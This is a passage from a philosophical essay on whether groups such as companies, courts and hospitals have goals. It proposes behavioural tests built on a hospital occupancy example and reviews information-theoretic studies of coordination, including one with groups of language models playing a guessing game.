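| Acquiescence | Members knowingly play their parts, willingly or not | That they play their parts, but less easily what they know |
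| An authorised voice | Members let a spokesperson settle what the group wants and thinks | Whether members' conduct follows the announcements |
| A constructed voice | Members combine their views by a procedure that keeps the group consistent | Little, unless the observer also sees how members vote |
| Commitment | The group can bind itself by what it says | Whether it keeps its word when breaking it would pay |

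Pettit uses "acquiescence" to mean something weaker than consent. A worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation has no real choice, but she still knows that her work contributes to the company. He thinks this separates human groups from ant colonies, whose members act more or less mechanically. But he accepts that colonies act for goals, so acquiescence is a fact about how people come to form group agents, not a requirement for every group with a goal.

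The idea of an authorised voice comes from Thomas Hobbes. A spokesperson in this sense decides what the group wants, rather than reporting it as a journalist might. The difference is hard to observe when an announcement is expected, because an accurate report and an authoritative decision would both match what the group does next. A surprising announcement is more informative. If a shop's director unexpectedly says that the shop now closes on Mondays, and the staff stay at home on Monday, her words probably changed the shop's plans. But Pettit admits that if one person always has this power, the group may be no more than a powerful individual with helpers, which was the difficulty with the manager of the radio station.

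Pettit explains commitment by the excuses a speaker gives up. Someone who reports an intention and then fails to act on it can say that he misjudged his own mind or that he has since changed it. Someone who *avows* the intention gives up the first excuse, and someone who *pledges* it gives up both. A group cannot say that its spokesperson misread its mind, because the spokesperson's words settled what the group intended. A group can also pledge. If a mill promises to supply a bakery with flour at a fixed price and still delivers after the market price has doubled, its behaviour is good evidence of a commitment. This is so even if the mill delivers only because it fears a lawsuit, since Pettit understands commitment as staking something on one's word.

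A honeybee swarm has no spokesperson and makes no promises, but it still gets all its members into one cavity. Of the five elements, only flexibility seems necessary for having a goal in the wide sense. The others help to explain how groups of people can have goals and how they deal with outsiders.

### Making sense of a group from outside

The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen requires less of a group. Lewis-Martin's *The Normativity of Group Agents* summarises her view, which applies Dennett's intentional stance to organisations. On this view, a group really has beliefs and goals if we can make sense of its actions by treating it as rational. The group must, for example, avoid contradictory beliefs and not act against its own best judgment. A hierarchy helps, because the goals of people lower down are means to the goals of people above them. A warehouse team, for instance, tries to load the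 vans by nine, which serves the sales director's goal of delivering on time.

On this view, decision procedures matter because they let others understand the group. If a court announced all three majority verdicts, nobody could tell from them whether it thought the defendant should pay.

Lewis-Martin raises the old objection that the view also covers thermostats, but anyone who uses "goal" in the wide sense can accept that. He also objects that interpretation makes lawmakers more likely to treat companies like people. Laws written this way have often failed, he argues, because a company cannot be scared, hurt or worried. But an interpreter who expected a company to feel shame would predict its behaviour badly, and by Tollefsen's own standard should stop expecting it. Lewis-Martin's objection that interpretation does not explain where a group's goals come from is fairer. We can make sense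 of a firm's conduct as a pursuit of profit without knowing why it pursues profit or how to make it stop.

### Groups that keep themselves going

Enactivists, who explain minds through the activity by which living things maintain themselves, trace goals to what a system needs to keep existing. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) applies three conditions for agency, proposed by Barandiaran and two colleagues in 2009, to groups. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease comes from the patient's own body, but it is not an action because it serves no such norm.

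Tomczyk says that a system that behaves like an autonomous one is not an agent unless it also has the right internal organisation, so her account is not behavioural. She thinks some groups have that organisation, because their members keep up the rules and relationships that hold the group together, largely by talking to one another.

The management theorist John Mingers doubted that groups can produce themselves in the required sense. A cell makes its own parts, but a company does not make its employees. Employees can also leave, or belong to several groups at once, so it is unclear where the company ends. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann's answer was that the parts of a social system are communications, not people. An order leads to an invoice, which leads to a payment and a receipt, so communications produce more communications. This gives the company a clear boundary, but only by placing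 all its staff outside it. Mingers replied that Luhmann never properly explained how communications arise from what people do. I find the reply convincing, because people have to write the invoices.

The boundary also depends partly on the observer. Tomczyk describes a cat that pulls her newborn kitten closer to keep it warm. The kitten is not the source of its own movement, but if we treat the family as a single system, the movement comes from inside it. Similarly, when a manager cuts a department's budget, we can describe this as one person acting on a group or as a company regulating itself.

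Lewis-Martin uses the theory to explain which goals a group will keep. A group needs certain things to survive, and these needs set its basic norms. Members can add others. The founders of a fast-food chain may close it on Sundays for religious reasons, and a clothing company may pay extra for ethically sourced cloth. Such norms last as long as the group can survive while keeping them, but they are always under pressure, because dropping them would make the group more secure. Researchers can test this by watching which norms firms drop in a recession.

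However, survival is a poor guide to the goals of many groups. A jury exists to reach a verdict and then disbands. A charity might work for thirty years to eradicate a disease and close when the last patient recovers. Lewis-Martin could treat eradication as an added norm, but that norm would explain nearly everything the charity did, including its closure.

### Can a group act without representing anything?

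Peck and Chemero (2024), in *Questioning Two Common Assumptions concerning Group Agency and Group Cognition*, would drop representations. They suggest that if the members of a group coordinate so closely that the result would count as an action in a single organism, we should count it as the group's action, whatever the members have in mind. They offer this as a sketch to develop and do not claim to have fully defended it.

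Their main example is navigation on American naval ships, as the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described it. Near land, the crew works out the ship's position every three minutes. Two sailors on deck sight landmarks and telephone the bearings to a third, who writes them down with the time. A fourth draws the bearings as lines on a chart. Their combined work gives the ship's position, and no sailor needs to know how to do the whole job or even what it is for.

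This is good evidence that a group can do a task that its members do not represent as a whole. But it is an odd example of doing without representations, since the bearings, the log and the chart all represent something. Peck and Chemero themselves report Hutchins's view that such crews are the best evidence for the theory that minds compute. The ants with the T-shaped load would be a better example for them, since nothing in that group serves as a chart.

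The proposal suits a behaviourist, but it too is overly broad. Peck and Chemero concede that it might make any biological system an agent, and respond that agency could come in degrees. They also want to count some patterns of discrimination as things that groups do, even if no member intends them. That seems hasty, because such a pattern may be no more a goal of the group than the twelve-week waiting list is a goal of the clinic.

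### Is it only the members?

Kirk Ludwig argues that when a group solves a problem, there is no group agent that solves it. To say that the group solved the problem means only that each member intentionally contributed to solving it. His account of companies, in *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), relies on roles that people collectively accept, such as director or treasurer. People perform the function of such a role partly by acting intentionally in it. On this kind of view, "the company bought the land" can be true because people in the right roles signed the right papers, even if the company has no mind that could want the land.

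Peck and Chemero reply that the sailors are not all trying to solve a common problem, since some may not know what the problem is. This counts against the claim that every member intends to contribute to the solution. But Ludwig could still give an explanation that mentions only people, by saying that each sailor intends to do his own job and that whoever designed the drill intended the jobs to fit together.

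Giulia Lasagni (2022) offers a different reply in *On What Makes a Social Group a Group Agent*, arguing that a group's ability to act depends on its structure, which its members' intentions may not explain. A few street musicians who start playing together create their own structure. The United States Supreme Court gets much of its structure from the Constitution and Congress, so without them, nine people with the same intentions as the judges could not form that court. Ludwig can accept this too if he reduces the court's actions to what people in general do, not just what the nine judges do. A recent paper suggests that the matter is still unsettled. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with an account, based on Michael Tomasello's research, of how individuals align their intentions.

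The reduction may well succeed and still leave the group with a goal, just as explaining a rat's behaviour by its nerve cells would leave the rat with one. Ludwig's best response is that directors and sailors have goals of their own that can explain what the group does, whereas nerve cells have none, and this is a real difference.

Robert Rupert objects that group states explain nothing further. Once we know how each judge voted and how the court combines votes, we can explain why the defendant has to pay. Adding that the court *believes* there was a contract doesn't seem to explain anything more.

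One reply is that many patterns of votes produce the same group state. Of the 64 possible patterns in the contract case, 16 give a majority for both premises. Someone who knows that the court accepted both premises can predict the verdict without knowing which of the 16 occurred. If a judge retires and the new one votes differently, the prediction still holds as long as both majorities remain. Rupert could say that this is a convenient summary and that the votes are still the cause. But people accept such explanations elsewhere, as when they say that a kettle boiled because the water reached 100°C, without asking for the speed of every molecule.

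His objection is strongest against a group that votes once and disbands, because the group has no other behaviour to predict. It is also a bigger problem for List and Pettit than for a behaviourist, because they credit groups with states that cause actions and so must explain what those states add. A behaviourist only has to show that the members' separate aims do not predict the group's behaviour as well as a group goal does.

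### Feelings, interests and rights

Having a goal in the wide sense does not imply being conscious. If it did, a thermostat would be conscious too. Some philosophers have asked whether groups might be conscious for other reasons.

Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) that materialists, who hold that minds are wholly physical, should take seriously the idea that the country is conscious. Most of them already think that rabbits are conscious, and would say the same of intelligent aliens with very different bodies. He imagines aliens whose thinking depends on millions of insects inside their heads. If these aliens can be conscious despite being made of separate creatures, it is hard to say why a country could not be. The citizens of the United States exchange huge amounts of information, and the country monitors its surroundings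 and defends itself. The conclusion depends on materialism, so a reader who finds it absurd may prefer to doubt materialism.

List reached the opposite conclusion in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018), although he called his argument tentative. He drew on integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how integrated a system's parts are. The parts of a brain are much more tightly integrated than the members of a company, so the theory gives little reason to think the company feels anything. The argument depends on this theory, which is disputed. List could hold this view and still think that companies are agents, so for him whether a group has goals is a separate question from whether it has feelings.

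In *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, Stapleton and Froese (2015) allow that people who interact may come to share a lived perspective, but they distinguish this from a single first-person perspective belonging to the group. They think the latter may require a living body.

It is a little harder to say whether a group has interests. Bankruptcy is in a sense bad for a company, just as drought is bad for a plant. But if the company doesn't experience the loss, it isn't obvious that the loss matters morally, apart from its effects on employees, customers and owners. List thinks group agents' lack of consciousness bears directly on their moral status. A company may need legal rights, such as the right to own property, but the case for granting them rests on how they benefit people.

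When Pettit calls groups "persons", he means that they can speak for themselves and answer for what they say, not that they have the moral status of human beings. We can therefore sue a company for breaking a contract without supposing that it has feelings.

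## What would a behavioural test of an organisation's goal have to include?

The studies of radio stations and car makers describe what organisations happened to do. Almost any such record fits some goal or other, so an investigator who wants to test for a particular goal has to settle several things before she sees the results. She needs:

1. a boundary around the organisation that does not depend on the supposed goal
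2. a measurable variable that describes the organisation as a whole
3. a candidate goal, fixed in advance
4. disturbances that push the variable away from the goal
5. a null model
6. a check that the pattern survives a change of members

### Where the organisation ends and what to measure

Suppose someone claims that a town's shopkeepers are jointly trying to keep the high street busy, but counts as members only the shopkeepers who stay open late and organise events. No shopkeeper's behaviour could disprove this claim, because anyone who works against the goal is excluded from the group.

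The organisation's boundary has to come from something other than the goal being tested, such as a payroll. In *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, Engel and Malone (2018) studied Wikipedia using a simple rule of this kind: everyone who edited an article belonged to its group. That presumably included people who made the article worse, so they could ask whether some groups produced better articles than others.

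Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, keeps the enactivist condition that an agent marks itself off from its surroundings, whoever is watching, so a boundary drawn for convenience is not enough. Customers are not part of a business, though it needs them as an animal needs food. A behavioural test can start by counting the people on the payroll as the organisation's members, then check whether the result changes when the boundary moves. For a hospital, the doubtful cases would include agency nurses and the family doctors who refer patients.

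A behavioural test needs a variable that describes the whole organisation, because otherwise an investigator can pick whichever incidents suit her. The choice of variable can also change the result. Cheng, Chang and Doya (2025), in *Information-Theoretical Analysis of Team Dynamics in Football Matches*, tracked the players in 34 matches from Japan's J-League. They scored how much better the state of the whole team predicted its own next state than the players did separately. When they described a team by how far its average position was from the centre of the pitch, the side with the higher score usually had more of the ball (a correlation of 0.79). When they described it by how similarly the players were moving, the correlation was only 0.06. Depending on which description she used, an analyst could have concluded that coordination matters a great deal for possession or that it doesn't matter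 at all.

### Fixing the goal and disturbing the organisation

Anyone who looks at the results first can call any outcome the organisation reached its goal. Testing a long list of candidate goals is not much safer. If each of 20 wrong candidates has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%.

The annual forecasts that Keum used as firms' targets avoid this problem, because managers publish them before the results are in. But a published target may be only an official goal in Perrow's sense. The investigator could instead infer a goal from the first half of the record and test it on the second half. Either way, the organisation must not change too much in the meantime. In their measures, Lee and McShea assume that a creature's structure stays stable while they observe it, and a firm that merges or reorganises halfway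 through would break that assumption.

A hospital that is 85% full all year may be working hard to stay there, or it may have steady demand. A test needs disturbances to tell the difference. A strike is a good example because it takes away an organisation's usual way of operating. If a railway's drivers walk out and the company puts managers in the cabs and hires coaches, it is pursuing the same outcome by other means.

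Lewis-Martin also thinks strikes show that a group's aims differ from its members', because otherwise most members could never strike against it. But a strike shows only that the aims the company pursues differ from the strikers', and those aims could be the directors' rather than the company's own.

### A hospital that aims at 85%

Suppose a hospital has 400 beds and aims to keep 85% of them occupied. An investigator records 60 weekly changes in occupancy and finds that 45 are in the direction of the target. A drop from 90% to 82% counts, although it overshoots. If the chance rate is 0.5, Lee and McShea's formula gives

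persistence = (45/60 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

A chance rate of 0.5 suits a hospital whose occupancy is equally likely to rise or fall from wherever it is. But most patients leave within days, so one week's occupancy may have little to do with the next. Suppose instead that each week's figure is an independent draw from a symmetric distribution centred on 85%. If this week's figure is above 85%, there are two possibilities:

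- Half of the time, next week's figure is below 85%, so the change is certainly downward.
- The other half of the time, both figures are above 85%. Either is equally likely to be the higher one, so the change is downward in half of these cases.

The chance of a change toward the target is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 75%. The same argument works in reverse for weeks below 85%. The hospital's persistence against this baseline is (0.75 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75), or 0.

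*Increments of Uncorrelated Time Series Can Be Predicted* derives the same 75% and presents it as independent of the distribution's shape, but the figure holds only if half of the values fall on each side of the target. If a share p of them falls above it, the chance that a change is towards the target is 0.5 + p(1 − p). A hospital that was above the 85% target in nine weeks out of ten would therefore have a baseline of 59%, and if 45 of its 60 changes were towards the target, its persistence would be 0.39.

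The investigator could instead count the changes that bring occupancy closer to 85%. A drop from 90% to 82% still counts, because the distance shrinks from five points to three, but a drop from 87% to 81% does not. If the weeks are independent, this week's distance and next week's come from the same distribution, so next week's is smaller half of the time and the baseline is 50%.

That 50% is an average over all weeks. According to MathWorld's *Reversion to the Mean*, the further a value lies from the mean, the more likely the next one is to be closer. If the investigator looked only at the tenth of weeks when occupancy was furthest from 85%, the following week would be closer to 85% about 95% of the time, even if nobody had tried to correct it.

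The regression fallacy is treating regression to the mean as a force that pulls things toward the average. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives Secrist's 1933 analysis of firms' profits as an example. It adds that if investment results are partly luck, the best funds of one year should be less exceptional the next, even if their managers are just as skilled. For the same reason, a firm that falls below its target, changes its strategy and then improves may owe some of the improvement to luck.

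A persistence of 0 doesn't show that the hospital has no goal. If its managers cancelled every disturbance within the week, the weekly figures would also look like independent draws around 85%. The investigator would need daily figures, or a disturbance too large to cancel so quickly.

For example, the hospital might close 40 beds for repairs. Its 340 patients would then fill 94% of the remaining 360 beds, and it would have to get down to 306 patients to return to 85%. Opening 40 extra beds would be a better test, because occupancy would drop to 77%. A hospital that only wanted to avoid overcrowding would leave it there, while one that aimed at 85% would look for another 34 patients.

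### When the people change

If a pattern in an organisation's behaviour disappears when one person leaves, the goal may have been that person's. Lewis-Martin points out that nothing fundamental changed at Apple when Steve Jobs died, which he takes to show that Jobs only served a function within the company's structure. This is weak evidence without some measure of what stayed the same. Jobs had also recommended his successor, who may have shared his aims.

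An organisation such as a charity may keep its goal through a complete change of staff only because it hires people who already share that goal. It would be more informative to change staff for reasons unconnected with the goal, for instance by rotating bed managers among several hospitals.

Football teams change members during a match. Cheng and colleagues followed ten outfield players per team through substitutions, but left out periods affected by a red card so that the numbers stayed equal. This was reasonable for their purposes, but those periods would be especially useful for testing persistence, because a sending-off disturbs a team and changes its membership at the same time.

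### Three rival explanations

Even if the hospital reliably recovers from disturbances, the hospital itself may not be what is aiming at 85%.

An organisation's members may have separate goals. Suppose a hospital has ten wards of 40 beds, and each ward's manager tries to keep 34 of them full. The whole hospital will then stay at 85% even if nobody pays attention to the total. An investigator could test for this by limiting one ward to 20 patients. If the managers act separately, the other nine wards will still have 34 patients each, and the total will settle at 326, or 81.5%. If the hospital regulates the total, the other wards will take 35 or 36 each to make up the difference. One person may be directing this, so the test also needs a change of members.

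Control may also come from outside the organisation. A regional health authority might keep the hospital about 85% full by sending ambulances elsewhere when it is fuller and sending more when it is emptier. If so, occupancy should stop returning to 85% when the authority suspends its instructions. If occupancy still returns to 85%, the hospital has a goal in the wide sense, even if the authority originally chose the figure.

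The hardest rival explanation to recognise is an equilibrium that no agent aims at. A market price is the standard example. Suppose that at a price of £p a kilo, coffee buyers want 100 − 5p tons a day and sellers offer 5p tons. At £10, both amounts are 50 tons. If a rumour pushes the price up to £12, sellers offer 60 tons but buyers want only 40, so sellers cut the price until it returns to £10. The price recovers from disturbances in either direction, yet every buyer would like it lower and every seller higher. Lewis-Martin treats talk of what "the market" demands as a metaphor for a pattern in what individuals believe and do.

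A lasting change in conditions will reveal the difference, though shocks alone will not. If growers' costs rise, so that they offer 20 tons less at every price, the two amounts become equal at £12. The price then returns to £12 after each shock, rather than to £10. An organisation that wanted the price to stay at £10 would resist the change. The International Tin Council, for example, bought and sold tin to keep its price between a floor and a ceiling, until it ran out of money in 1985.

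Occupancy could settle at a steady level, as the clinic's waiting list did at twelve weeks, if patients and family doctors avoided the hospital when it was busy. Closing a neighbouring hospital would then raise that level. A hospital with a target of 85% would try to get back to it, perhaps by discharging patients sooner.

| What keeps occupancy at 85% | One ward is held half empty | The authority suspends its instructions | A neighbouring hospital closes |
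|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital as a whole | Returns to 85% | Still recovers | Returns to 85%, if the hospital has the means |
| Ward managers, separately | Stays at 81.5% | Still recovers | Returns to 85% |
| The health authority | Returns to 85% | Stops recovering | Returns to 85% |
| Patients' and doctors' choices | Returns to 85% | Still recovers | Settles higher |

Each rival explanation fails a different test, so the investigator needs all three tests. Several causes may also operate at once. A hospital that fails to get back to 85% may still be trying to, so she should look for cancelled operations and early discharges as well as checking the total.

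If an organisation temporarily moved away from its apparent goal in order to reach it later, that would be further evidence that its behaviour is not just an equilibrium, since a market price does not do this. Watson's account of agency emphasises this kind of delayed gratification. For example, a hospital with too few patients might cancel a week of operations, emptying more beds, to train its surgeons in a procedure that will later bring patients in.

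### Looking for coordination in the data

Investigators can rarely rearrange a hospital's wards, so it would help to detect coordination from records alone. Riedl (2025) developed a test of this kind in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. It checks for *synergy*, which is information that several members provide together but none provides alone.

Suppose two people each hold up a red or a blue card at random, and a bell rings if the colours differ. Seeing one card doesn't help predict whether the bell will ring, but seeing both shows for certain. Together, the cards give one bit of information about the bell, which is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the two people always held up the same colour, and the bell rang for red, either card would be enough. Information that several members of a group each provide on their own is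 called *redundancy*.

Riedl used a guessing game in which ten copies of the language model GPT-4.1 each chose a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low. The copies could not communicate and had no information about how many players there were.

Identical players usually get stuck in this game. If the target is 73 and there are ten players, they total 70 when everyone guesses 7 and 80 when everyone guesses 8. The group can succeed if seven players guess 7 and three guess 8, so players who receive the same feedback have to respond differently from one another.

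Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the models received only the rules and some advice on strategy. In the second condition he also gave each model a personality, and in the third he also told it to think about what the others might guess. His main measure was

S = I(V<sub>t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>) − Σ I(X<sub>k,t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>)

V is the group's error, X<sub>k</sub> is the difference between player k's guess and an equal share of the target, t is the round, and I is the information that one quantity gives about another. Σ sums over the players. If S is positive, the group's present error predicts its next error better than the players' separate contributions added together.

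The formula penalises agreement between players. Riedl's main analysis recorded each error only as relatively high or low, so there was at most one bit to predict. If all ten players provided the same half bit of information about the next error, the formula would subtract five bits from at most one and give a negative score, even though the players were closely aligned. Riedl therefore also measured synergy between pairs of players, and how well three players together predicted the next error.

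He used several null models. Swapping guesses between players within a round destroys any lasting roles, and shuffling short blocks of rounds destroys longer-term patterns. He also removed the behaviour expected of simulated players who halve the range of possible answers each time and ignore everyone else.

| | Plain | Personalities | Personalities and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
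| Three players together predict the next error | No | No | Yes |
| Pair synergy beyond that of the simulated players, in a finer-grained analysis | No | No | Yes |

On the main measure, the typical score was above zero in all three conditions, but only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance. The evidence is strong only when all the groups are combined. The measure can therefore suggest that groups of this kind tend to coordinate, but it is little use for judging one particular hospital.

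The results also depend on the null model. In the finer-grained analysis, the groups that thought about others were the only ones to pass when Riedl removed the behaviour of the simulated players (p = 0.025), but the only ones to fail when he removed just steady trends over time (p = 0.99). He considers the comparison with simulated players stricter. It is also more relevant here because it accounts for what the members would have done on their own.

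Synergy is not the same as having a goal. The plain groups had plenty of synergy but little common direction, and groups in the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often they found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy on its own predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl suggests that redundancy keeps the players aligned on the target while synergy reflects their different roles. His instructions gave the groups the goal of matching the number, so he did not have to discover it.

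*Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) gives another reason for caution by proving that, on average, synergy outweighs redundancy by a growing margin as systems get larger, so finding synergy in a company of 10,000 people would be unsurprising. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, what to predict and over what period, or how to measure redundancy. Riedl's original study used only one game, and he notes that information is hard to estimate reliably from short records.

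### Similar tests on people

People played the same kind of game before language models did. Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, tested 18 groups of between two and 17 people. When the only feedback was "too high" or "too low", groups of two or three took about seven rounds on average, and groups of ten or more took about 12. In the large groups, individuals settled into more consistent ways of reacting, and groups whose members differed more from one another finished sooner.

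Although this looks like a division of labour at the level of the group, a group can reach its target about as quickly as real players do even if no member thinks about what the others are doing. Roberts and Goldstone also simulated players who each kept adjusting their guess by the same amount while the feedback stayed the same, and tended to make smaller adjustments when it changed. The simulated groups took 10.3 rounds on average and the real ones 10.5. The simulated players were not independent, however, since each responded to feedback that depended on everybody's guesses.

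Engel and Malone used a related measure, phi, which comes from the theory of consciousness that List applied to companies. It estimates how much information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. They calculated it for four-person work groups from who was communicating at each moment. Groups with higher phi tended to do better on a range of tasks, but the correlation was 0.37, so phi accounted for only about 14% of the variation in performance. Groups that wrote better Wikipedia articles also had higher phi.

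Phi also rose over six years in a sample of internet traffic, although Engel and Malone had no clear measure of how well the internet was performing. The people and computers on the internet have many different aims, so this is an example of integration growing without an obvious common goal.

The football study shows again why a baseline matters. Cheng and colleagues found that the attacking team's score rose during the minute before a shot. When they based the score on the team's average position, it rose by 0.0084 per second before a shot, but also by 0.0076 per second in randomly chosen minutes. Most of the increase was therefore unrelated to shooting. The contrast was much clearer when they used distance from the centre of the pitch, with slopes of 0.0035 before a shot and 0.0004 in random minutes.

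### Which requirements can behaviour meet?

An outside observer can measure a hospital's occupancy, watch what happens after a disturbance, and compare the hospital before and after its staff change, all without knowing what anybody thinks. She can also test a candidate goal by behaviour alone, whether the idea came from an annual report or a guess.

Behaviour only partly determines who belongs to an organisation. An observer can see who turns up for work and whose instructions other people follow, but an agency nurse and a permanent one may behave identically on the ward. If the test result is the same with or without the agency nurses, the observer does not have to decide whether they belong.

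The null model is the hardest requirement to meet. An investigator may be able to tell from the weekly figures whether successive weeks are independent, but not what the ward managers would do if each cared only about her own ward. An experimenter studying ants can isolate some workers and give them the same choice as the colony. A ward manager's job hardly exists outside a hospital, so the investigator would have to compare hospitals that manage their beds centrally with hospitals that leave it to the wards. If she can't find such hospitals, she has to rely on a theory of what the managers want, or ask them.
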